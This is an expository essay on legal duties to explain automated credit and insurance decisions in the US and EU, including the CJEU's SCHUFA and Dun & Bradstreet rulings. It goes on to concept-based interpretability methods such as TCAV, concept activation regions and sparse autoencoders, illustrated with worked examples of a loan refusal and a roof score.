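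Regulators are now working out what to ask insurers for. Twelve states spent much of 2026 testing a common set of questions about insurers' AI, which PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) describes as neither a certification nor a new law. The NAIC planned to consider adopting the questions at its fall meeting. Rodriguez's *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (4 December 2026) reports that Connecticut also wants insurers to have a way to halt unauthorized actions by AI.

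Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, a 2021 insurance statute separate from the state's 2026 law on automated decisions, prohibits insurers from using external data or models that unfairly discriminate. The state's governance rules under this statute have applied to life insurers since November 2023 and to car insurers and health plans since October 2025. A further rule, which would require insurers to test their decisions for differences by race and ethnicity, was still a draft, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Declined by a machine?*.

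According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), one advantage of regulating governance in this way is that the regulator does not need to fully understand how a complex model works. The regulator can also use explanation methods that are too unreliable to prove compliance with a precise rule, since several inconclusive tests may together justify a design choice. This standard is much easier for concept-based methods to meet than the standard for a letter stating why one customer lost a policy.

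In the European Union, the rules depend on the type of insurance. The AI Act classes systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals as high-risk in life and health insurance, but not in home or car insurance. In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion to national supervisors on AI outside the high-risk class. The opinion interprets existing insurance law and creates no new duties. In it, EIOPA expects insurers to fit their explanations to the recipient, with plain language for customers and more detail for supervisors. A customer refused home insurance may have a stronger claim under data protection law because declining cover could count as a significant automated decision, as Browne Jacobson's *Explaining artificial intelligence* notes.

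### A roof scored from the air

A fictional insurer in Florida buys an aerial photograph of every house it covers. Its neural network scores each photograph from 0 to 1 for the risk of a roof claim, and the insurer does not renew policies on houses that score above 0.70. A retired teacher's house scores 0.81. The photograph has 400 by 400 pixels, each with three colour values, so the network takes 480,000 features as input.

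Federal law does not help her, because no credit report played a part in the decision and the company that took the photograph is not a consumer reporting agency. An NCOIL-style state law would not help either, because it covers only credit data. But the Florida Statutes' *Specific reasons for denial, cancellation, or nonrenewal* requires every notice of nonrenewal to come with specific reasons, "including the specific underwriting reasons, if applicable". That wording is broad enough to cover a decision based on a photograph.

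An insurer's letter telling a homeowner only that her roof's risk score was too high would be as vague as a lender's letter telling an applicant only that his credit score was too low. "Condition of roof" would be a little better, but she still wouldn't know whether she needs a gardener or a roofer.

The insurer could instead send her a pixel map, a form of feature attribution that colours each pixel of the photograph according to how much it contributed to the score. On her map, a patch of 9,000 pixels on the north slope is bright red. Together these pixels added 0.30 to her score, or about 0.00003 each.

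The map shows her where to look but not what is wrong. The patch might be moss, the shadow of an oak, a water stain or a repair in darker shingles. She could clean off moss or cut back the oak, but a stain might need a roofer, and a repair should not count against her. An underwriter would also have to guess from the map which of these the network reacted to. A location alone is therefore hard to accept as a specific underwriting reason.

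It would still be worth enclosing the map, because if the red patch were on her neighbour's garage, she would see that the insurer had scored the wrong building. She could not learn this from a phrase about roofs.

A homeowner who is given "moss on the roof" as the reason can look for the moss, pay someone to remove it, or reply that the dark patch in the photograph is a shadow. A human inspector might have given the same reason, because moss holds water against the shingles. If she had the roof cleaned in May and the photograph dates from February, a receipt for the cleaning should be enough to challenge the decision, but she needs to know the date of the photograph and preferably see the photograph itself.

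Florida's duty to give reasons does not clearly cover the photograph. In Illinois, she could ask for the information that supports the insurer's reasons, although the insurer might object that a photograph of a roof is not personal information. Under New York's circular letter, she could ask for the specific data behind the decision.

Like "irregular income" in the photographer's letter, "moss on the roof" is an accurate reason only if the network used it. Suppose the network actually reacts to shade, because shaded houses had more claims in the data it learned from, and moss usually occurs with shade because it grows there. Because of the letter, the teacher pays 600 to have the moss removed, but when the insurer takes a new photograph, her score falls only from 0.81 to 0.79. Her roof did have moss, but the moss was not why she lost her policy. A fall to 0.45 would have supported the insurer's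 explanation without proving it, because cleaning also makes a roof lighter and the network might respond to any dark colour.

California already requires something close to a concept-based explanation for wildfire risk. Since 2022, section 2644.9 of Title 10 of its Code of Regulations has applied to insurers that use wildfire scores in setting home insurance prices. They must tell owners their score, which characteristics of the property influenced it and how to improve it. Owners can also appeal the score. An explanation such as "no cleared strip around the house" might meet this duty, but a pixel map would not. The regulation lists protective measures, such as fire-resistant vents and a clear zone of five feet around the building. Developers therefore know which concepts they need labelled examples for, a situation in which Doshi-Velez and colleagues expected few difficulties. However,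 a network trained on photographs may still rely on something that is not on the list.

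## Meaningful information about the logic involved in European law

In the European Union, the most general right to an explanation comes from data protection law, so it covers lenders, insurers and phone companies. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing.

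Article 22 defines the relevant decisions as those that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

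Suppose the photographer lives in Germany and applied online. The GDPR's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of an Article 22 decision, so she can ask the lender about the logic involved.

For years, scholars disagreed about whether "meaningful information about the logic involved" had to include an explanation of an individual decision. The GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, which is in the preamble and guides interpretation but creates no rights by itself. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued that people could learn only how a system works in general. They pointed out that Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase for information that companies give when they collect data, before they have decided anything. Selbst and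 Powles (2017) disagreed in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, arguing that information is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

### When a score is itself a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected credit bureaus' argument that they need not explain their scores because it is lenders who refuse loans. A woman whom a lender had refused asked SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, for the data it held about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

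The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If it had accepted SCHUFA's argument that the bureau decided nothing, the bureau would not have had to explain its scores, and the bank could not have explained them because it generally doesn't know how the bureau calculates them.

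The ruling also affects whether scoring is lawful, because a score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The CJEU left the German court to determine whether Germany's law on scoring provides one.

The Court did not specify how strongly a lender has to rely on a score. A bureau has clearly made a decision if the lender refuses everyone who scores below 600. It probably hasn't if a loan officer considers the score alongside other information and often lends to people with low scores. The photographer's lender fed her bureau score of 640 into its network along with 1,800 transactions. If a different bureau score would rarely have changed the outcome, the bureau owes her no explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The lender does, but it may only be able to tell her that the 640 counted against her, not why the bureau gave her that score. An American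 lender would at least have to pass on the bureau's key factors. The Court's ruling lets applicants find out how the bureau scored them when lenders use simple cut-offs, but some applicants may be unable to when a network combines the score with many other sources.

### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

The leading case on the content of an explanation is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The company objected that this was a trade secret, but an Austrian court ruled against it in 2019. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It added nothing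 after the ruling. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, thought this was enough, so CK went to court again.

The explanation also seemed to be wrong. The information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the phone operator had refused her because of an assessment that she couldn't afford €10 a month.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended giving her enough information to check the calculation. She would get the data used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

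The CJEU set a different standard. It noted that some language versions of the GDPR stress that the information should be useful or relevant, and others that it should be important. It decided that all these meanings apply. The words used for "logic" in the Czech and Polish versions translate as "procedure" and "principles". The Court concluded that a person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a specific result.

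The Court held that the right to meaningful information about the logic involved includes a right to an explanation of the individual result, which largely settles the scholars' dispute. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

The words "actually applied" matter most for concept-based explanations, because they rule out describing how a system is meant to work or a calculation other than the one behind the decision. If the Vienna court confirmed that the real assessment differed from the one described to CK, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

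The Court also ruled that a company can't answer simply by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the computation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The 330,000 pages of weights would fail for this reason, and so would a record of every multiplication the network performed on the photographer's file. But the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. A lender that uses a large network therefore has to simplify, but the judgment contains no test of how much accuracy the explanation may lose.

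Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour, who advised the CJEU on the case, had proposed that the explanation be complete enough for the person to verify a "causal link" between the method and criteria used and the result. He also thought it should state how the company weighted the criteria. The judges did not expressly adopt either requirement. A causal test would have been hard for post-hoc explanations to meet, since a lender can find a concept in a network's activations without knowing whether it affected the score. National courts may still impose a similar test by relying on the words "actually applied".

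The English text of the judgment also says that the person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union differs slightly, adding "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but it is hard to explain a procedure without saying how it uses the data.

### Explaining a result by varying the data

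The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court could, for example, find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

A list of changes to single transactions would be useless to the photographer, but the lender can change many records at once. Suppose it keeps her total income the same but moves some client payments so that at least one arrives every month. It also deletes the overdraft fees, because with steadier income she would not have overdrawn her account. The network scores the altered file at 0.18, below the limit of 0.20. The lender could then tell her that it would have approved the loan if, with the same total income, she had received a client payment every month and paid no overdraft fees.

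This explanation uses a loan officer's concepts but describes a variation in the applicant's recorded data, as the Court suggested. The lender can produce it without examining any activations. But the result depends on which records the lender changes. If it moves the payments but leaves the overdraft fees in the file, the score might be 0.22, and she would still be refused. A letter that mentioned only irregular income would then be misleading, because more regular payments alone would not have got her the loan.

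### Trade secrets

Under EU law, a trade secret is secret information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has made reasonable efforts to protect. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

A company that claims secrecy must therefore give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The same applies to data about other people, such as the comparison scores the Vienna expert wanted. The applicant may get a shorter explanation as a result, but the company can't use secrecy to refuse all information.

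The Advocate General expected few conflicts between the duty to explain and trade secrets, since companies don't have to disclose their algorithms. Concept-based explanations should rarely cause such a conflict, because a competitor learns little from a sentence like "irregular income raised your score". A full list of concepts with the size of each effect would reveal more, and applicants might use it to make their accounts look better than they are.

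The procedure could also make concept-based explanations more trustworthy. The photographer cannot check whether irregular income affected her score, but an authority could ask for the network and the experiments behind the lender's claim, and have an expert repeat the experiments. The authority does not have to wait for the lender to claim secrecy, because the GDPR lets authorities demand any information they need for their work.

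### The separate duty for consumer credit

Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a more specific right (European Union, 2023). If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. The consumer can also express a view and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. Member states have had to apply national laws implementing the directive since 20 November 2026, so courts have had almost no time to interpret it.

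The word "involves" makes this right broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which requires a decision based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer had looked at the photographer's score and then refused her, the lender might dispute that the GDPR applied, but the directive would still cover her. The lender also owes the explanation when a credit bureau calculated the score. Since lenders generally do not know how bureaus calculate scores, they will need contracts that require the bureaus to tell them.

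The directive is narrower in that it protects only consumers. If the photographer wanted the loan for her studio, she would have to rely on other laws. American credit law treats her almost the same whether she borrows as a consumer or for her business.

The directive also limits what lenders may consider. According to a summary by the European Parliament, they must assess relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and this information must be necessary and proportionate. "Irregular income" clearly fits this description. If the lender instead discovered that its network penalised purchases of airline tickets and explained this honestly, people could object that it should not have considered those purchases in that way.

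### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. It covers most uses the act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring of individuals and pricing of life and health insurance. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, but it need not be fully automated.

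Under Article 86(3), however, this right exists only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Górski therefore argues that the Consumer Credit Directive is the main source of the duty in consumer credit. This is convincing for an ordinary refusal based on a credit score, but Article 86 may still matter in some cases because it covers the whole decision, while the directive requires an explanation of the creditworthiness assessment. Suppose an AI system recommends refusing an applicant with excellent credit because the lender already has too many loans in her region. An explanation of her creditworthiness would not tell her why she was refused, so Article 86 could help her. It could also help the photographer seeking a loan for her studio if a loan officer was involved and the GDPR did not apply.

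It is uncertain whether Article 86 already applies to credit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk systems, including those used for credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Article 86 still applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026, but the provision that classifies credit scoring as high-risk applies only from 2 December 2027. A lender can argue that until then it has no high-risk system whose decisions it must explain. An applicant can reply that Article 86 refers directly to the act's list of uses and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too.

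If a private company is already using a system by that date, the act applies only if the company later makes significant changes to the system's design. A lender that starts using a network in 2027 and does not significantly change its design might never have to give an explanation under Article 86.

The July amendment did not change Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission had separately proposed a GDPR reform in November 2025 that included new wording for Article 22.

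One part of the amendment makes it easier to look for sensitive concepts such as religion and health. To test whether a network has inferred this information about applicants, a lender needs examples labelled with it, which the GDPR generally prohibits the lender from using. The amended AI Act allows companies that build or use AI systems to process such data in order to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, such as synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. If a lender found that its network treated pharmacy purchases as a sign of illness, it might also have found a violation of Article 22(4) of the GDPR, which prohibits automated decisions based on health data in most circumstances.

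### Fines for unexplained refusals

German authorities have fined companies for failing to explain automated refusals of credit cards. In 2023, Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 for refusing to give a customer a comprehensible explanation of why it had rejected his application, according to BlnBDI (2024), the commissioner's office. This was more than half of the total it fined private organisations that year. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Deutsche Kreditbank* names the bank and lists violations of Articles 15(1)(h) and 22(3), among others. The commissioner, Meike Kamp, said that companies that make automated decisions are "obliged to justify them in a valid and comprehensible manner" (quoted in IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making*).

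In 2025, Hamburg's authority imposed a larger fine of €492,000 on a company that had automatically rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit (HmbBfDI, 2025). The company had then failed to explain the decisions adequately when the customers asked. The authority reduced the fine because the company had cooperated and made considerable efforts to improve its process, and the company accepted it.

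Austria's data protection authority sent a circular to the credit bureaus' trade association on 11 March 2025, less than two weeks after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, to draw attention to the special right to information about credit scoring (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

Authorities fined both German companies for telling customers too little, so neither fine shows how an authority would treat a clear, specific explanation that was false. CK's case is closer, but her dispute began with a contradiction she could see herself. A customer given the false explanation "irregular income" might have no reason to doubt it.

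### Does "irregular income" explain the logic?

The photographer asks which of her data the lender used and how. The lender considers four answers.

| Draft answer | Does it identify the data? | Does it explain how the lender used them? |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | No | Not intelligibly |
| A copy of her 1,800 transactions | Mostly | No |
| "Irregular income" | Only by implication | In part |
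| "Irregular income", with the data and a variation | Yes | Yes, if it is accurate |

The copy of her transactions omits her bureau score and does not show what counted against her. She is still entitled to the copy under another part of Article 15, and she needs it to check for errors such as a stranger's overdraft fees.

If the lender's only explanation is "irregular income", she knows what counted against her but has to guess whether the lender used payments into her account, a tax return, the word "freelance" on her application form or something else. The phrase also wrongly implies that the lender looked only at her income, although the network processed every supermarket purchase.

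The fourth answer could read: "Our system used your credit bureau score and the date, amount and description of every transaction in your account over 24 months. In five of those months, no client paid you. This and your overdrafts raised your estimated risk. We would have approved the loan if the same income had arrived every month and you had paid no overdraft fees." This answer is short enough to be intelligible, and she can object that her savings covered the five months. It resembles the disclosure of inferences in Colorado's draft rules.

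Under European law, a lender giving such an answer does not have to show that irregular income was a "factor actually scored", as it would in the United States. The CJEU requires an explanation of procedure and principles, and "irregular income raises the estimated risk" can be a principle even if no recorded input has that name. But the network must actually have applied that principle. If the network reacted to airline tickets instead, the fourth answer is as defective as the one CK received, however clear it is.

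European law may also treat gaps in an explanation differently. If the lender's concepts account for only half of the difference between the photographer's score and that of someone it barely approved, an American letter cannot fill the gap with "other factors". Under the GDPR, the lender should probably disclose that half of the difference is unexplained, because the Court interpreted the right as covering "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles. Knowing this would help the photographer decide whether to ask for a human review. But disclosure might not satisfy the law, since the lender still could not explain that half and could not use the network's complexity as an excuse.

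## Concepts located inside a trained network

To find out whether the lender's network responded to irregular income, someone has to examine its activations. The best-known method uses concept activation vectors (CAVs), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* for networks that classify photographs. The method does not change the network, so a lender could apply it to a model already in use.

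### From examples to a direction

The analyst first defines the concept by collecting examples. For "irregular income", these could be the transaction histories of 200 people with gaps in their income, plus 200 histories picked at random from the lender's files. The examples need not come from the data that trained the network. Sometimes a few are enough. Kim and colleagues got a sensible result for one class of pictures with 30 examples per concept, taken from an image search.

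The analyst then runs all 400 histories through the network and records the activation for each at one layer. A real layer would produce hundreds or thousands of numbers per person, but the layer in this example produces only two. The photographer's activation is (4, 5), and a nurse with a steady salary has an activation of (3, 2).

Next, the analyst trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose training produces the rule "irregular if 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ is greater than 5". The photographer gets 2.4 + 4.0 = 6.4 and the nurse gets 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4.

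On a graph with a₁ and a₂ as its axes, the rule is a straight line with irregular incomes on one side. The CAV is the vector at right angles to this line (its normal), pointing towards the irregular incomes. Its coordinates are the classifier's weights, so v = (0.6, 0.8). The analyst doesn't need to rescale it, because its length is already 1 (0.6² + 0.8² = 1).

Before using the CAV, the analyst should test the classifier on examples it has not seen. If it does no better than guessing, the layer does not represent the concept in a form that a linear classifier can detect. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers could recognise colours in every layer of an image network, but recognised objects and people better in later layers.

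Another check is to sort inputs by how closely their activations align with the CAV. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest. A loan officer could read the 20 bank statements that align best with "irregular income". If those statements show frequent flights but few gaps in income, the CAV represents travel instead.

### What a TCAV score of 0.85 asserts

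An accurate classifier shows that a layer contains information about irregular income, but the later layers may not use it. To check this, the analyst needs the gradient of the refusal score, the number that the network converts into a probability of default in its last step. The gradient lists how fast this score rises as each number in the activation increases. If the photographer's gradient is (2, −1), raising a₁ by 0.01 adds about 0.02 to her refusal score, and raising a₂ by 0.01 subtracts about 0.01.

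The sensitivity S is the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves along the CAV:

S = gradient · v = 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 0.4

S is positive, so a small move towards irregular income raises the photographer's refusal score. A move of 0.01 adds about 0.004. The effect of a change can depend on the rest of the activation, so another refused applicant might have a gradient of (1, −1) and therefore an S of −0.2.

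The general formula has the same form. If f(x) is the layer's activation for an input x, and h is the function by which the later layers turn that activation into the score for a class, then

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

TCAV score = (inputs in the class with S > 0) / (all inputs in the class)

TCAV stands for "testing with CAVs". Suppose the lender calculates S for 200 refused applicants and gets a positive value for 170 of them. The TCAV score is then 170/200 = 0.85, which means that for 85 percent of these applicants, a very small shift of this layer's activation along this CAV would raise the refusal score.

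This does not mean that 85 percent of them had irregular incomes. The nurse could be one of the 170 even if the lender refused her because of her debts. Irregular income may also have contributed little to anyone's score, since an S of 0.0001 counts as much as an S of 0.4. The photographer is one of the 170, but the TCAV score does not show how much irregular income contributed to her refusal. To explain that, the lender would need a method that works for individual applicants.

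A low score can also mislead. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out that a concept that never affects the class score gets a TCAV score of 0, just like one that always lowers it. The paper proposes giving each input a graded value, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half.

The TCAV score also depends on the choice of layer. Many networks compute their output score as a weighted sum of the last layer's numbers. At that layer the gradient is the same for every applicant, so S is too, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. A lender that reported a TCAV score of 1 would seem to have found the same effect in 200 cases, although it had made only one comparison.

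### Testing against random examples

Any two sets of examples will produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with new random comparison examples each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the concept had no consistent effect. They also apply a stricter significance threshold to account for testing multiple hypotheses. In one layer of an image network, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test.

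*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a slightly different test, which compares the concept's scores with those of random "concepts" made from unrelated examples. If random sets of bank customers often scored 0.9, the lender's 0.85 for irregular income would be unremarkable.

A concept can pass the t-test even if its effect is small. Suppose 500 runs give an average score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The test statistic is 0.02 / (0.1/√500), or about 4.5, well above the usual cut-off of about 2. The concept is statistically significant, although it raises the class score for barely more than half of the class's examples. Results can also vary with the random examples and, according to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), with the layer.

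Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions, some of which were wrong. Each network could rely on the picture, the caption or both. To find out which it used, they tested it on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions made more mistakes. The TCAV scores closely matched these results.

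The researchers also showed 50 people pixel maps for two of these networks, similar to the map that the Florida insurer might send the retired teacher. People used the maps to identify the more important of the two concepts and were right only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. This is a good argument for naming concepts in explanations, but the concepts in this experiment, a picture and its caption, are much easier to separate than irregular income and freelancing.

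TCAV can also reveal unintended associations. In a widely used image network, Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although gender was not among the network's labels. A lender could test for gender the same way if it had suitable examples and could lawfully use them.

### Choosing examples from tables and transactions

Pictures of stripes are easy to collect, but a concept like "irregular income" is not directly visible in a table. *TabCBM*, a paper on concept-based models for tables, notes that research has focused mainly on images and graphs.

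One solution is to define a concept as a condition on the columns of a table. Pendyala and Choi (2022) did this in *Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data*, using a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Their five concepts included "age < 25" and "education = doctorate". The concepts' scores followed the same order as the shares of low earners in the corresponding groups. (Pendyala and Choi averaged S instead of counting positive values, so their scores are not shares.)

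They also found that the examples have to be realistic. When they filled each column with random values, which can produce combinations such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate, the resulting CAVs were unreliable. Examples from a generator that had learned which values occur together worked about as well as real ones.

CAVs are more useful for concepts that combine several features than for one like "age < 25", which is a single feature with a cut-off. A lender could test the effect of that concept more directly by changing the age in the application. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) studied a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, using data on 171,942 men. The network did not receive the grade from 1 to 5 that doctors give these cancers, but it did receive the two scores from which they calculate it. Classifiers could recognise each grade from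 the network's activations with 90 to 100 percent accuracy.

The equivalent in lending might be "high debt relative to income" in a network that receives only the amounts of debt and income. High classifier accuracy would not prove that the network used this ratio, because the classifier may be able to work out the ratio itself as long as the activations retain both amounts.

For transaction histories, the lender could write a rule such as "no client payment in at least four of 24 months". The photographer has five such months, so the rule applies to her. Because the rule is explicit, she can check it against her own bank statements.

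But this rule selects mostly freelancers, who may also buy more airline tickets. If the comparison group consists of random customers, the classifier may simply learn to recognise freelancers. Kim and colleagues' remedy is the relative CAV, which replaces the random examples with examples of a contrasting concept. The lender could compare freelancers with gaps in their income to freelancers who are paid every month. The Florida insurer could compare mossy roofs in full sun to clean roofs in the shade, so the classifier cannot rely on darkness alone.

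The order of transactions can also matter. "Rising card debt" and "falling card debt" might involve the same monthly interest charges in opposite order. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* extends TCAV to data recorded over time and evaluates it on intensive-care records, where order can matter too.

Some concepts depend on expert judgement. For *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (2021), Belém, Balayan and colleagues at the fraud-detection company Feedzai had about 6 million online payments, but people had labelled only about 1,300 of them with concepts. To create more labels, they reused existing fraud rules. If a payment triggered the rule that a user had tried several cards in the past week, it received the labels "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". Experts checked the links between rules and concepts, but not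 every label.

*DiConStruct* (2024), also about payment fraud, uses 1,934 hand-labelled transactions to train models that label the rest. *ConceptDistil* (2022) tested such labelling models. Given one payment with a concept and one without, the models ranked the one with the concept higher about 76 percent of the time. Both projects trained new networks to produce explanations instead of computing CAVs, but CAVs based on such labels would reflect the labels' errors. A lender might then write "irregular income" in its letters even though many of the examples used to define that concept were people with steady incomes.

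### Concept activation regions

A CAV assumes that a straight boundary can separate examples of a concept from other examples. This may be false even if the network distinguishes them clearly. Suppose the activations form four clusters:

| Group | Typical activation | Irregular income? |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers with income gaps | (1, 5) | Yes |
| Seasonal workers | (5, 1) | Yes |
| Salaried employees | (1, 1) | No |
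| Pensioners | (5, 5) | No |

No straight line separates the two groups with irregular incomes from the other two groups. An analyst who tried only a linear classifier might wrongly conclude that the network does not represent irregular income.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a concept activation region, the part of the activation space where examples of the concept predominate. For an activation h, they calculate

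density(h) = average closeness to examples with the concept − average closeness to examples without it

A function called a kernel measures closeness, giving high values for nearby points and low values for distant ones. In practice, a support vector classifier defines the region, though the region could also be defined as wherever the density is positive. The classifier can draw curved boundaries and needs to store only some of the examples. On handwritten digits, heartbeats and photographs of birds, it recognised concepts in new examples substantially more accurately than a linear classifier.

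Because a region does not have a single direction, Crabbé and van der Schaar use a different score, TCAR, which is the share of a class's examples whose activations lie inside the region. If the score for refused applicants is 0.85, the activations of 85 percent of them lie in the region where irregular incomes predominate. If the score for approved applicants were also 0.85, irregular income would be a poor explanation for refusals.

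Crabbé and van der Schaar report that TCAR scores correlate much better than TCAV scores with the true share of each class that has a concept. For the bird photographs, the correlations were 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV. But this comparison favours TCAR, because TCAV is not designed to measure how common a concept is. A property that every member of a class has can have no effect on the network's output, and a low TCAV score would then be correct. For a refusal letter, a concept's effect on the network's score matters more than how common the concept is.

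Regions can still help explain which inputs mattered. Crabbé and van der Schaar use feature attribution to find the inputs that place an example in a region. For the photographer, this could show whether the months without payments or the airline tickets put her there. Colorado's August draft would require companies to provide similar information by identifying the data behind an inference.

### Finding concepts without labels

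All these methods require someone to suggest the concept first, so they can miss a principal reason that nobody thought to test for.

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE) looks for concepts by clustering, or grouping similar items. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes it as an evolution of TCAV that needs no concept examples. The Florida insurer could use ACE to cut photographs of high-scoring roofs into patches, run each patch through its network and group the patches with similar activations. ACE would then compute a TCAV score for each group. One group might consist of dark green patches and score 0.9.

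Someone still has to look at the patches and name the group. If it contains both moss and shadows, calling it "moss" would mislead the homeowner. ACE also cannot easily find concepts that do not fit into a patch, such as the distance between the house and the nearest tree. It is less clear how to divide a bank statement than an image. Cutting it into months would hide card debt that rises over several months.

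*DiConStruct* favours concepts from experts, partly because unsupervised methods can more easily produce meaningless ones.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that analysts train on the activations of the network they are studying. It describes each activation as a combination of a few units from a large collection. Researchers usually call these units "features", although they are not recorded inputs. Analysts want each unit to stand for one thing, unlike the original network's neurons, which often respond to several.

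The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a list z that states how active each unit is. The decoder then tries to rebuild h from z. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard version:

z = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise the loss. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second part penalises activity in the units, which keeps most of them at zero. λ sets how much the second part counts.

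Suppose the activation is (3, 4), and three units stand for the directions (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The decoder rebuilds the activation exactly if the first unit alone is active with value 5, or if only the second and third are active, with values 3 and 4. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so training favours using the first unit alone.

Many newer versions have no such penalty and keep only the most active units. For example, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) kept 64 of 16,384 units at a time in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.

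The loss does not refer to words or credit decisions, so the result is a numbered list of units that a person or a language model has to name afterwards. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an automated procedure. One language model reads excerpts that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it more weakly, then describes the unit in a sentence. A second model reads only this description and some new excerpts, and predicts which of them activate the unit. Some of the excerpts are deliberately difficult because they activate a similar unit instead.

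A lender naming units in a credit model would also need to test the names on difficult examples. Suppose an analyst names a unit "irregular income" when it responds to freelancing. Using that name, the analyst would still correctly predict that the unit is active for the photographer and inactive for the nurse. The predictions would be wrong only for people such as freelancers with steady incomes, so the test has to include them.

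In an experiment from *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), a language model described one of its own units as "The seriousness, credit, or financial risk associated with an entity". This suggests that general language models represent something like credit risk, but it does not show how a credit-scoring network treats applicants.

### How accurate the names are

Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested automatically generated names for units on a large scale in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They checked each name against 100 text sequences that activated the unit and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, while guessing would score about 0.5. A quarter of the names scored below 0.62 and another quarter above 0.8. A score of 0.72 means roughly 56 wrong predictions out of 200, a high error rate for a phrase that a lender might put in a legal notice.

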